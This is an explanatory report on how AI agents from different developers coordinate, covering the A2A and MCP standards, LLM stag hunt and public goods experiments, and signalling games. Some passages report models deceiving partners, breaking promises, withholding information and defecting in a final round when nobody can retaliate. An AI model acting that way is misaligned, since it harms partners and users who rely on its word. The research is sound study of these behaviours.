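# Coordination and exploration among AI agents built by different developers

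## What changes when agents come from different developers

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as by sending messages, editing files, placing orders or steering a vehicle. Many of today's agents run on large language models, which also power chatbots such as ChatGPT. As people and companies use more agents, those from different developers increasingly encounter each other and often have to work together.

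Agents from different developers already work together on Huawei's phones. Celia, the assistant in the phones' operating system, can pass jobs to agents inside other companies' apps. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Tencent's WeChat is among the first large apps to connect with Celia, so a user can start a WeChat message or video call by asking the assistant. Huawei did not write WeChat's software, so Celia has to work with whatever WeChat sends back.

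Celia and WeChat have little to disagree about when a user wants to call a friend, but agents handling a purchase have more. Google Cloud and PayPal are extending the same communication standard so that a shopper's agent and a merchant's agent can negotiate over products, prices and delivery. Suppose the merchant's agent quotes $100 for headphones and says only two pairs are left. The shopper's agent has to estimate the other side's goals, which might be to get a high price, sell quickly or clear old stock. It also has to estimate the other side's strategy, since the price might fall if the shopper waits, or the offer might lapse. Because the claim about stock could be true, out of date or invented, the agent also has to judge data quality, meaning how accurate, complete and honest the information is.

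It is hard to tell from the outside whether another agent is lying, mistaken or following a different convention. If the bill comes to $120, more than the merchant's agent quoted, that agent may have lied, used an old price list, or left out tax because that is its developer's convention. The right response differs in each case, and one unexpected bill is not enough to identify the cause. Researchers use the term "partner model" for an agent's running estimate of another agent's goals, strategy or reliability.

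An agent's provider is the organisation that builds or supplies it and decides how to train it and what to tell it. In a single-provider system, one organisation supplies all the agents, while in a multi-provider system several do, and none of them can control or inspect the others' agents.

### What one provider can supply

A single provider has several ways to spare its agents this guesswork.

| What a provider can give its agents | What the agents gain |
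|---|---|
| The same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) | Each agent's own likely choice serves as a forecast of its partner's |
| Joint training | Their habits fit together, even where a habit is arbitrary |
| Common instructions | Words, file formats and rules of precedence mean the same to all of them |
| A common objective | No agent gains by misleading another |
| Pooled data | An agent can trace a figure back to its origin |
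| A central controller | One process divides up the work and settles clashes |

Shared weights, joint training and common instructions mainly help agents predict each other's strategies. A common objective removes uncertainty about other agents' goals, to the extent that training instills it, and removes one motive for sharing bad data. Honest agents can still be wrong, so the provider also needs pooled records or some other way to check the data. A central controller helps most, because agents that are assigned their tasks have less need to predict what others will do.

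Some of these advantages are weaker than they look. In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that even copies of the same model could fail to match each other's choices, though they note that providers may tune a model to work well with copies of itself, for instance as helpers inside one program. A language model's output is partly random, and copies with different roles read different prompts, so one copy's choice is a useful guide to the other's only if the model would choose the same way each time.

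A provider may also choose not to use the advantage of holding all its customers' data. A company that runs personal assistants for millions of people could technically let every assistant read every customer's email. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication is coming. How will it work?*, describes the usual safeguard, in which developers add a filter, which the agent cannot change, to the database query so that each assistant can read only its own user's messages.

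### Model, provider and owner

Two agents from one provider can still have different owners, if "owner" means the person or organisation that an agent works for. Hylak gives an example from Instinct, a personal agent that users have begun sending to talk to other people's agents. One user had their Instinct agent ask their sister's for her Netflix code. The same company supplied both agents, but the decision to share the code was the sister's. Hylak also says that a roommate's agent should be able to find out whether Hylak recently bought dish soap, but not what the most embarrassing purchase on the account was. Even if both agents had identical weights, they could not work out from those weights what each owner is willing to share.

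Hayler and colleagues note that in coding software such as Cursor, agents running on different providers' models write code together and may all be working for the same customer. Two start-ups can also rent the same model from one lab and give it opposing instructions, creating a multi-provider system of nearly identical agents.

Experiments seldom vary all of these factors at once. A common design compares a same-model team, whose members all run one model, with a mixed team, whose members run different ones. This is a fair test of how well agents anticipate each other's strategies, but researchers often give every member the same task, and the comparison then reveals much less about conflicting goals or dishonest data. The mixed team doesn't necessarily do worse, because copies of one model can all miss an error that a different model would have caught.

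### Games, policies and conventions

Researchers usually describe encounters between such agents as games. A game has states (the situation at each moment), observations (what each agent can see of the state), actions, and rewards (numbers that score the result). A policy, often written π, is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. J(π) is the expected total reward for a set of policies, usually with later rewards counting somewhat less.

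Agents can have shared or separate rewards. Hayler and colleagues study the fully shared case, in which all agents receive the same reward but each sees only part of the environment. This is called a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, where "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the agents' actions. A shopper and a merchant have separate rewards. Both gain if the sale goes through, but a higher price benefits the merchant at the shopper's expense.

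A shared reward removes the conflict, but the agents still have to coordinate. Suppose a call between two assistants drops. The reward is 1 if exactly one of them calls back and 0 otherwise, because if both call they get a busy line, and if both wait they are never reconnected. Provider A trains its agents to call back if they made the original call, while Provider B trains its agents to call back if they received it. Each rule is a convention, meaning one of several equally good ways to act together, and it works only if everyone picks the same one.

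Self-play pairs a policy with the partner it was developed with, usually a copy. Both providers' agents score 1 in self-play. Cross-play pairs policies from separate development, and Hayler and colleagues score it by averaging over the two ways of handing out the roles:

cross-play score = ½ × [J(A's agent calls, B's agent receives) + J(B's agent calls, A's agent receives)]

When A's agent placed the call, both agents ring, and when B's agent placed it, both wait, so the cross-play score is ½ × (0 + 0) = 0. Neither provider's own tests could reveal this problem, and more practice against copies of itself would only strengthen each agent's habit.

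Zero-shot coordination means working with an unfamiliar partner from the first encounter, without joint training or prior agreement on the task. Developers may still agree in advance on a common method for training their agents, provided that it is not tied to a particular game. For example, they could agree to train agents to avoid signals whose meaning is arbitrary.

### Learning while others learn

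An agent that faces the same choice many times can learn from the results. In the simplest version, the bandit problem (named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine), the agent repeatedly picks one of several options with unknown average rewards and sees only the result of the option it picked. Exploitation means picking the option that looks best so far, while exploration means trying an uncertain one in order to learn. Regret is the total reward lost by not choosing the best option every time.

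Much of the basic theory assumes that each option's average payoff stays fixed. The averages may change if other agents are learning in the same environment, a difficulty known as non-stationarity. Suppose an agent sends a parcel every day with one of two couriers. It estimates from early trials that courier A is worth 10 a day and courier B is worth 6, so it settles on A, and any further day with B would add 4 to its regret. Ten days later, another provider's agent tries A while experimenting and stays because it has no better option. A's vans are now crowded, and A is worth only 4 a day to each agent.

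The first agent rates A by the plain average of its results since it settled there. After n crowded days that average is

(10 × 10 + 4 × n) / (10 + n)

which falls below 6 only once n passes 20. The agent therefore spends 21 days collecting 4 when B would have paid 6, a regret of 42. When it finally leaves, A becomes worth 10 again to a lone user, counting whichever agent is there. The first agent, now with B, sees no sign of the change.

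The size of the loss depends on what the agent is compared with. Much of bandit theory compares a learner with the best single option held throughout. Using courier B for all 31 days would have earned 186, and the agent earned 184, a loss of only 2. The loss is 42 only when the agent is compared with one that switched on the day the newcomer arrived.

A provider running both agents could have announced the arrival or assigned each agent a courier. An agent on its own can give less weight to old results. It would then have left A sooner, but its estimates would have rested on fewer days, so a single late delivery might drive it away from a good courier.

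### What a protocol carries

Agents can sometimes work out terms without a protocol, but companies that link their products want something more dependable. Two open standards now give them a common format. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects an agent to tools and data sources. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Celia and WeChat use, lets one agent delegate work to another. According to Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026), the appeal is that businesses no longer have to build a custom connection for each pairing.

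*A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), a guide for software builders, lists four things that A2A standardises. An agent card is a file at a fixed web address that states what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as submitted, working, completed, failed or rejected. Messages carry text, files or structured data, and an artifact is whatever the task produced. By design, agents cannot see each other's tools, memory, models or plans. A shopper's agent can thus learn that the merchant's agent offers price quotes and that a quote is on its way, but not how the merchant's agent arrived at the price.

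Even declared skills can be misunderstood. In the guide's second part, Ghumare explains that a skill on an agent card consists of names, tags and examples with no fixed meaning, so a model or hand-made table still has to match jobs to agents. A request is even vaguer because it has no field for the skill the caller wants, and the receiving agent has to infer it from free text, according to *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), a post from AGNTCY, a project that builds identity tools for agents. The agent doing the work also sets its own "completed" status, which means that the work has stopped, and the client still has to check whether the work is any good.

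An agent card can also carry a signature. Version 0.3 of A2A introduced this option, and version 1.0 specified how to produce and check signatures. The Agentic AI Foundation presents signed cards as a way to verify identity. Ghumare takes a narrower view, which fits better with how digital signatures work, that a valid signature shows only that nobody has altered the card since the holder of a certain key signed it. This helps against an attacker who copies a trusted card and changes only the address to which clients send their work. Clients must still decide whether to trust the organisation behind the key with that work. AGNTCY makes the same distinction for its own credentials, since checking one establishes where an agent comes from but not whether to trust the issuer.

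Permission is also only partly standardised. The A2A specification lets an agent pause a task to ask for authorisation, and a chain of delegating agents can pass the request up until it reaches a person. The specification does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it.

In MCP, a tool's description can also be false. A user's program may skip a confirmation prompt for a tool labeled read-only, but a dishonest supplier can put that label on a tool that deletes files. The maintainers call such labels hints on the project's official blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026) and tell client programs to distrust them unless they trust the source. Where users need a guarantee, the maintainers recommend network controls or a sandbox (a sealed-off environment for running code). Those controls can limit what a dishonest tool does to a computer, but they don't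 ensure that the information it returns, such as a stock count, is true.

### Where the standards stand

Google launched A2A in April 2025. Version 1.0 followed in March 2026 and version 1.0.1 in May. On 17 August, the project joined the Agentic AI Foundation, which the Linux Foundation hosts. More than 150 organisations support A2A, including direct competitors.

MCP reached its fifth release on 28 July 2026, and developers download its software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The next release is due on 30 March 2027, under the twice-yearly schedule that Model Context Protocol announced in November. Work on agent identity is unfinished. *The New MCP Roadmap* (Soria Parra, 2026) listed it among the project's priorities in August, and the working group on it was still forming when Model Context Protocol updated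 the roadmap on 16 November. MCP's authorisation procedure is designed for a person with a browser who can give consent, but the caller is increasingly an agent whose user is elsewhere.

On 7 December 2026 OpenAI, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, announced that they are developing standards for sharing customers' information across AI agents (PYMNTS, *Tech Giants Team Up to Make AI Data Portable*, 2026). Their letter, Interoperable Context (2026), lists instructions, skills, documents and knowledge bases as examples of what should move freely. But it accepts that conversation histories, memories and other internal states may stay private, and that providers may need to protect information about their models.

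If the effort succeeds, a customer could give agents from several providers the same instructions and some of the same data, two of the advantages that a single provider has today. This would mainly benefit an owner who runs all the agents involved, such as a firm with coding agents from three suppliers. A shopper and a merchant do not want to share their files with each other, and competing providers have reason to withhold anything a rival could learn from. In the letter, the four companies commit to adopting and extending common standards, but the letter sets no deadline and contains no new specification. Neither Google, where A2A began, nor Anthropic, where MCP began, is among the four.

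## Four language models in a stag hunt

A protocol that delivers an agent's promise cannot make the agent keep it. In some situations an unenforceable promise is still enough, and the standard example is a game called the stag hunt. Several hunters each choose between a stag and a hare without seeing what the others choose. Anyone can catch a hare alone. The stag is worth more, but hunters who go after it get nothing unless enough others join them. Everyone does best if all hunt the stag, so the hunters share a goal.

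Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, ran a four-player stag hunt with Mistral's Mixtral-8x22B, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, Meta's Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. If all four hunt the stag, each scores 10. If anyone hunts a hare, the hare hunters score 3 each and the stag hunters score 0.

### How confident a player must be

Let P be the probability that the other three all hunt the stag. A hare pays 3 for certain, while the stag pays 10 with probability P and nothing otherwise. The stag is the better choice when

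10 × P > 3, or P > 0.3

The 30% threshold applies to the chance that all three of the others cooperate. If each does so independently with probability q, then P = q³, and q must exceed the cube root of 0.3, so the player needs to be about 67% confident in each of them. With two players the required confidence would be 30%, and with ten it would be 87%.

Copies of one model may not choose independently. If the other three always made the same choice, they would act as a single partner, and 30% confidence in that partner would be enough. A same-model team could then cooperate with less trust than a mixed team would need, even if its members were no more likely to hunt the stag. Real copies do not always choose alike, so they fall somewhere between independent partners and a single one.

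The requirement also depends on how many hunters the stag takes. Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026), in *Be Careful Who You Trust*, give a general condition for N players of whom at least M must hunt the stag. Let S be the probability that at least M − 1 of the other N − 1 players do so. The stag is worth choosing when

(payoff if the hunt succeeds) × S + (payoff if it fails) × (1 − S) ≥ payoff from a hare

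In the experiments these payoffs are 4, 0 and 2, so S must be at least one half. With five players and three needed, a player must be about 39% confident that each of the others will hunt. If all five were needed, this would rise to 84%.

Liu and colleagues checked whether language models behave as if they had such a threshold. Each group consisted of copies of one of seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. Players moved in turn and saw what earlier players had reported. A simple rule estimated q from the share of stag reports so far in the round and compared it with the threshold. It matched 83% of 2,852 choices, but only about 62% of those made by the small Llama-3.1-8B. Liu and colleagues point out that the match does not mean the models calculate a probability.

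### What a one-word message changed

Without communication, the four models in Madmoun and Lahlou's mixed groups never hunted the stag. When the researchers let each player broadcast one word before choosing, cooperation rose to 96.7%. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they do not directly affect payoffs or bind the sender. "Stag" made up 73% of the words in cooperative rounds, and vaguer words such as "together" worked less well. The players could rely on a word they all understood, which agents without an agreed code cannot do.

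Madmoun and Lahlou also formed groups from two pairs of models, each pair from one family. These groups cooperated 52.2% of the time without messages and 100% with them. Their average score over three rounds rose from 17.9 to the maximum of 30.

The current version of the paper gives lower cooperation rates with messages, 48.3% for the mixed groups and 50.0% for the paired ones, and Madmoun and Lahlou's March 2026 abstract repeats the 48.3%. Both look like half the true rate. The paired groups scored 30.0 with no variation, which is possible only if every player hunted the stag in every round, a cooperation rate of 100%. A likely cause is that the count included both of a player's moves in each round, sending a word and choosing an animal, when only the choice of animal could count as cooperation. *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou, 2026), a follow-up that shares an author,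 cites 96.7% for the mixed groups.

The paired groups seem to show an advantage for agents from the same developer, but each group contained two model families. Testing a single-provider team would require four copies of one model playing the same game. The published prompts also don't identify the other players' models, so the pairs probably did better because they behaved alike rather than because they recognised each other. Madmoun and Lahlou do not say how many stag hunts they ran, and all four models date from 2024.

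El Mir and colleagues repeated the version with messages using the same four models, in 20 games of five rounds. All four players hunted the stag in 77% of rounds, and individual players did so 89% of the time. They also tried groups that included GPT-4o and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. When each player saw messages from only two of the other three, without being told that any were missing, every set of models succeeded in at least 96% of rounds.

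When El Mir and colleagues told the original four models about the missing messages, success fell to 5%. The researchers suggest that the models began to worry about what the unseen player intended. However, the prompt in this condition also included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?", which may have caused this worry.

Copies of one model can fail without messages too. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) paired copies of four small models in several games. In one game, Harmony, one action is better whatever the partner does, so there is no conflict or risk. Two copies of Qwen 2.5 7B still alternated between the good and bad actions in 591 of 600 silent games. Short messages before each round made play much steadier on average across the games, including the stag hunt, and raised scores. The benefit varied by model, and in the stag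 hunt, copies of Falcon 3 7B became hardly any steadier.

### When one player breaks its word

El Mir and colleagues next replaced one player with a program that always said "stag" but hunted a hare. The group could no longer succeed, because catching the stag required all four players. The other players chose the stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% of the time in the second.

The models reacted differently to the broken promise. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hares for the rest of the game, while Qwen and Llama usually went back to the stag at least once. The models that tended to switch averaged 2.42 points a round, and those that kept trying for the stag averaged 0.45. A developer that tested its agent only against copies of that agent would see just one of these reactions. GPT-4o sometimes hunted a hare in the first round, after everyone had promised to hunt the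 stag. In one game, its written reasoning described differences in how the players had capitalised "stag" as a possible sign of uncertainty.

The lying program earned 3 a round when honest cooperation would have earned it 10, so it is a better model of sabotage or a fault than of self-interest. A group can still succeed with such a player if the task is less demanding. In Liu and colleagues' game, where a hunt needed three of the five players, a program reversed some players' choices before the others saw them. The hunt succeeded 97% of the time when the program reversed one player's choices and 12% of the time when it reversed four players' choices.

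### A game in which goals partly conflict

Madmoun and Lahlou also tested messages in a public goods game, where each player gains by letting the others contribute. Each round, four players receive 20 tokens each and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot and divide it equally among the four. Players can then spend tokens to punish each other, and each token spent takes three from the target.

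When the multiplier is 1.6, a player who contributes one token gets back 1.6 / 4 = 0.4 of a token and loses 0.6. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who keeps all 20 while the other three contribute everything ends with 44. When the multiplier is 4.0, a player who contributes one token gets one back, so contributing loses nothing and helps everyone else. This version therefore has almost no conflict between a player's own interest and the group's.

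| Multiplier | Messages | Contribution rate | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

Messages raised contributions at both multipliers, but at 1.6 the average payoff fell by almost a third. Madmoun and Lahlou attribute the drop to players exploiting and punishing those who announced cooperative intentions.

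The payoffs with and without messages may not be comparable, though. At a multiplier of 4.0, full contribution pays each player 80 a round, or 800 over the ten rounds that the paper describes. The reported 480.0 is exactly what six rounds of full contribution would pay. The silent games must have been longer, because six rounds at a 55% contribution rate would pay only about 318. If the games with messages lasted six rounds at both multipliers and the silent ones lasted ten, then at 1.6 the players earned about 21 tokens a round with messages and 18 without. Messages would then have raised payoffs per round, so the reported fall is weak evidence that messages did harm.

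Madmoun and Lahlou say they confirmed their findings on GPT-4o and o1-preview. This check, which also used GPT-4o-mini, covered only the public goods game with a multiplier of 4.0, where cooperation went from 0% to 100%. It did not include the stag hunt or the public goods game with a multiplier of 1.6.

Lack of communication caused waste even at 4.0, where agents lose nothing by contributing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* describes a similar failure in a task where agents could help at no loss to themselves and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached only 17% of the best possible group result, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Some capable models withheld information although they gained nothing by it. Common goals therefore don't guarantee cooperation, even when one organisation writes all the instructions.

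### Why talk settles one problem and not the other

In Madmoun and Lahlou's stag hunt, a player that expects the others to believe its promise to hunt the stag does best by keeping it, since it then scores 10 instead of the 3 it would get for a hare. A player that plans to hunt a hare gains nothing by lying, because it scores 3 whatever the others do. The word "stag" is therefore believable, and if all four players say it, each player's confidence in the others can rise above 67%.

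A small change to the payoffs can weaken this. In Lorè and colleagues' two-player stag hunt, a hare hunter scores 3 if its partner hunts the stag and 1 if its partner also hunts a hare. Even a player planning to hunt a hare therefore wants its partner to hunt the stag, which gives it a reason to say "stag."

In the public goods game at 1.6, contributors and free riders both want the others to contribute, so both have reason to promise large contributions. Promises alone do not remove the incentive to free ride, because even a player that believed all of them would earn more by keeping its own tokens, unless it expected to be punished or to lose the others' cooperation in later rounds.

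Language models often keep such promises anyway. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran a five-player game with a multiplier of 1.6, using models from six developers. All the players in a group were the same model. Public messages raised cooperation, defined as contributing anything, from 59% to 92%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised its average contribution from 10 tokens to the full 20. Qwen Plus broke about a third of its promises. The exact rates are uncertain because each condition had only five games, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate was 96% in one run of the silent condition and 55.5% in another.

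Seyedin and colleagues also put models from five of the six families in each group. With an elected manager who could reward and punish, every mix reached 99–100% cooperation, and even Qwen, which contributed nothing in silent groups of its own copies, always contributed something. Without the manager, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in mixes with Qwen and barely changed in the one without it. Cooperation in a group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent stayed at 99.5% without a manager.

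Punishment by fellow players may be less effective among language-model agents than among people. When players could punish each other, people in an earlier experiment contributed about 12 tokens more in the final round, but *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that language-model agents contributed slightly less.

A deceptive player can profit when other players believe its promises. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had four copies of Gemma 3 12B play a game about maintaining a shared orchard. They told one copy to deceive for its own benefit and the other three not to take advantage of anyone. Allowing messages raised the deceiver's payoff from 3.76 to 7.13 a round and cut each of the others' from 2.14 to 1.38. In a two-player prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by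 defecting but both lose if both defect, deception worked badly because the partner could stop cooperating. The orchard's benefits went to everyone, so the honest players could not exclude the deceiver.

Developers' models differ far more in their willingness to cooperate than in their ability to coordinate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models from seven developers. Their coordination scores ranged only from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of the difference than its size, reasoning ability or generation did. These were mostly repeated games, in which cooperation can bring later benefits. *CoopEval*, a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation, found that recent models consistently defect in one-shot dilemmas.

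A partner's past behavior may not predict how it will act when the incentives change. Affonso found that in ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth, when nobody could retaliate. A new version of a model can also behave differently from the one it replaces. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while among Google's Flash models it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. A provider can retest its own agents together before an upgrade, but it may have no warning when another provider's agent changes.

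## Signalling to a partner with no agreed code

The word "stag" helped the four hunters because it already had the same meaning for every model. Hayler and colleagues studied a game called Cat and Dog, in which one of the two players can send a signal whose meaning they have never agreed on.

Alice and Bob are on opposite sides of a wall. Alice's side holds either a cat or a dog, with equal chance, and Bob tries to guess which. Both players receive the same reward, which is 10 for a correct guess and -10 for a wrong one. Alice moves first. She can switch on a light on Bob's side or leave it off, and neither choice changes the reward. She can also remove the wall so that Bob sees the animal, which reduces the reward by 5, or end the game at once for a guaranteed reward of 1. If the game continues, Bob can guess or take a guaranteed 0.5 instead.

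### When a free signal is worth the risk

"On" could mean cat and "off" dog, or the reverse. Either code works perfectly and earns 10 if both players use it. The rules give no reason to prefer one, because swapping the labels "on" and "off" leaves the game unchanged.

Suppose Bob reads the light correctly with probability p and always guesses. The pair's average reward is then

10 × p − 10 × (1 − p) = 20p − 10

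Removing the wall subtracts 5 from the reward but lets Bob guess correctly for 10, which guarantees a total of 5. Using the light is better on average only if 20p − 10 > 5, or p > 0.75, where p is the probability that Bob reads the light correctly. If p = 0.5, signalling with the light earns 0 on average, which is worse than ending the game immediately.

A developer whose agent uses "on" for cat therefore needs more than three-quarters of its possible partners to do the same. A whole population of signalling agents needs even more agreement. If a share q of them use the more common code and the rest use the other, two agents picked at random match with probability q² + (1 − q)², which exceeds 0.75 only when q is above about 85%.

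A single provider can write a code into its agents' instructions and collect 10 every time. Two providers with no agreed code can still collect 5, as long as both agents recognise that they don't share one. The light is cheap talk, like the messages in the stag hunt. Alice cannot use it to explain what it means, whereas agents in an open conversation could at least ask each other what their signals mean.

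### Two opposite codes that both seemed natural

Hayler and colleagues told the models that they would play with independently developed partners and should aim for a high score. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 played Bob. Gemini acknowledged in its written reasoning that neither code was better and that removing the wall would guarantee 5. It still chose to signal, reasoning that "on" usually goes with the first option, cat. GPT-5.2 guessed dog, reasoning that "on" was an active warning and so naturally meant dog. It never considered settling for 0.5, and the pair lost 10.

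The researchers also gave each model the same situation 100 times to see how it usually played. Grok 4.1 Fast, Ministral 14B and Qwen3-Max-Thinking switched on the light whichever animal they saw, so their signal carried no information. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, made the arithmetically best choices. As Alice they removed the wall, and as Bob they declined to guess from a light alone.

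Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for cat, so two copies of it could coordinate. Other models could not rely on their copies to share a code. When the prompt said that the partner was an identical copy, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 5% of trials, down from about 75%, and otherwise switched the light on for both animals. It acted as if its copy would understand the signal, but it had no consistent code. A provider that wants its agents to share a code therefore still has to specify one.

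### Results across nine small games

Cat and Dog was one of nine games, each built around a particular coordination problem. In one part of the study, five models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.2) wrote programs that could play either role. The table gives the share of games in which the pair failed. In Cat and Dog, a pair fails if it scores 0 or less.

| Game | What the players must do | Program with its own partner | Two runs of one model | Two different models |
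|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat and Dog | Signal or reveal | 0% | 37% | 51% |
| Ad hoc conventions | Build a code over ten rounds | 0% | 13% | 39% |
| Ad hoc conventions, scrambled | Do so when Alice cannot see which signal Bob receives | 9% | 32% | 28% |
| Tiny Hanabi | Show which card one holds through one's move | 1% | 22% | 31% |
| Tiny Hanabi, symmetric | The same, with two equally good codes | 0% | 3% | 3% |
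| Brittle bridge | Cross without both staying on too long | 24% | 10% | 18% |
| Narrow tunnel | Swap ends through a one-person gap | 7% | 20% | 17% |
| Matrix game | Choose matching cells in a grid | 0% | 7% | 7% |
| Permuted levers | Pick the same lever, seen in different orders | 38% | 10% | 12% |

In Cat and Dog, the programs averaged 9.75 with their own partners and −0.51 with those of another model, close to the 0 expected from random guessing. When programs from separate runs of the same model were paired, Gemini 3 Pro scored 10 and GPT-5.2 scored 9.5, but Claude Opus 4.5 scored −7.5. Each of these three scores is based on only three pairings.

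In the lever game, Claude's programs averaged 2.3 out of 10 with their own partners, but 9.2 with another run's program and 6.2 with other models' programs. A likely reason is that a program and its own partner followed the same rule. If both players always copy the lever the other chose last, they keep swapping and match only if they matched at the start, which has a one-in-five chance and gives an average of 2. If one stays put and the other copies, they match from the second round on and average 9.2.

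Identical behaviour can cause the same trouble on real roads. Hayler and colleagues based the narrow tunnel game on a video of two Waymo cars at a tight spot, each trying to let the other through. Yielding works well when the other driver is an assertive human, but two cars from one company can end up waiting for each other.

The researchers also tested models that chose each move themselves instead of writing a program. To limit costs, they ran all nine games this way only with two copies of GPT-5.2 or two copies of Grok 4.1 Fast. Both models failed at most 2% of the time in the tunnel and lever games, and between 4% and 53% of the time in the other seven.

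### How wording changes the signal

A language model reads a description of the game, and the wording can suggest a code that the rules don't specify. This helped in the symmetric version of Tiny Hanabi, where the first player can signal whether its card is numbered 1 or 2 by playing A or C. The models independently matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order, and averaged 9.5 out of 10 across different models. Earlier coordination methods ignore what labels mean, so they would have taken the safe option, which scores 8.

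In the original Tiny Hanabi, the only code that can earn 10 every time is A for card 2 and C for card 1, the reverse of alphabetical order. Some models worked this out from the rewards while others used alphabetical order, and the cross-model average score fell to 6.5.

Even models that all look for an obvious order may choose different ones. In the ten-round game, Alice had to use a square or a circle to tell Bob whether the correct lever was blue or red. Three models used sensible schemes that were incompatible with one another. Grok 4.1 Fast typically followed the order in the prompt and paired the square with blue. Gemini 3 Pro sorted the words alphabetically and paired the circle with blue. DeepSeek V3.2 revealed the first answer, then used the square for "same as last time" and the circle for "changed".

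Small changes in wording also affected the Cat and Dog results, though the rewards stayed the same. When Hayler and colleagues replaced "on" and "off" with a red and a blue light, OpenAI's models removed the wall more often and the two cautious small models removed it less often. A German translation made Qwen3-14B more likely to end the game early. Translation can also reverse alphabetical codes, since "cat" comes before "dog" but "Hund" comes before "Katze". Two providers could run into this problem if they describe the same website to their agents in different languages.

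Models from different developers coordinated well when they could infer a signal's meaning from the situation. In Hint-Guess, one player shows a card from its own hand to point to a target card in the partner's hand. Sometimes the best hint shares no feature with the target, and the guesser has to rule out the cards that a more direct hint would have indicated. Pairs of models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI won every game in three kinds of situation and 92% of games in the hardest kind.

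### More reasoning does not reliably help

In Cat and Dog, GPT-5 mini's average score fell from 3.2 at low reasoning effort to 0.9 at high effort, although longer reasoning usually helps models in mathematics. Hayler and colleagues found that longer reasoning made the smaller models more likely to invent a convention and assume that their partner would follow it.

Newer, larger models tended to improve with effort. Claude Opus 5 never removed the wall at low effort but removed it 74% of the time at high effort, while Grok 4.5 rose from 26% to 49%. But GPT-5.6 Sol removed it only 11% of the time even at high effort, far less often than the older GPT-5.2. An upgrade that improves an agent in other ways can therefore make it worse at coordinating with unfamiliar partners.

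### A shared statement of principles

Hayler and colleagues proposed that developers who do not share a signalling code could still agree on a written definition of how their agents should act without one. They call this a coordination-friendly definition. Under their definition, an agent should avoid any action that depends on an arbitrary convention. The agent can test for this by asking whether another, equivalent code could replace the one it has in mind, and whether the players could swap roles without changing anything.

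Grok 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.2 played Cat and Dog with and without the text. Without it, the twelve mixed pairings averaged 2.9, over only five games each. With it, every pair removed the wall in every game and scored 5. Showing the models examples of good coordination from other games was less reliable, and some pairs still averaged −1.

The same text hurt performance where agents could have built a code together. In the ten-round game, two copies of GPT-5.2 averaged 83 without the text and 50 with it, because with it they paid to reveal the answer every round. Pairs of Grok 4.1 Fast failed on the brittle bridge 14% of the time without the text and 30% with it, because each agent waited for the other to go first. The text also helped the programs little outside Cat and Dog and one other game.

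The researchers then had a language model propose and test changes to the text. The best version told agents to prefer actions that would still make sense under several plausible readings by the partner. It worked better than the handwritten text for Grok 4.1 Fast and brought modest gains in pairings between different models. Either version helps only if the other developer adopts it too.

### Other-Play and off-belief learning

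Before language models, researchers built the same caution into training. Hengyuan Hu and colleagues introduced two of the main methods, Other-Play in 2020 and off-belief learning in 2021.

During training, Other-Play randomly relabels things that the rules treat as interchangeable. In Cat and Dog, Bob would see "on" as "off" in half of the games. Any code would then succeed half the time and earn 0 on average, while removing the wall would still earn 5, so the agents would learn to remove it. Two developers would only need to agree on using Other-Play for their agents to learn the same strategy. However, someone must first identify the interchangeable parts, which is easy for a light but hard for a busy kitchen or a website.

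Off-belief learning trains Bob to interpret Alice's earlier choices as if she had made them at random. A random Alice would switch on the light as often for a cat as for a dog, so Bob learns nothing from the light and does better to settle for 0.5 than to guess. Alice expects this response, so she expects to earn 0.5 by signalling, 1 by stopping and 5 by removing the wall. Bob can still use what he sees once the wall is removed, because that does not depend on why Alice removed it. Training can then repeat in stages, with each stage's policy replacing the random partner in the next.

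The method needs a simulator that can replay imagined versions of the game, and its repeated stages take a lot of computation. It also leaves agents unable to use a code they have just built with a partner, like the agents that kept revealing the answer in the ten-round game.

### Programs that models test and revise

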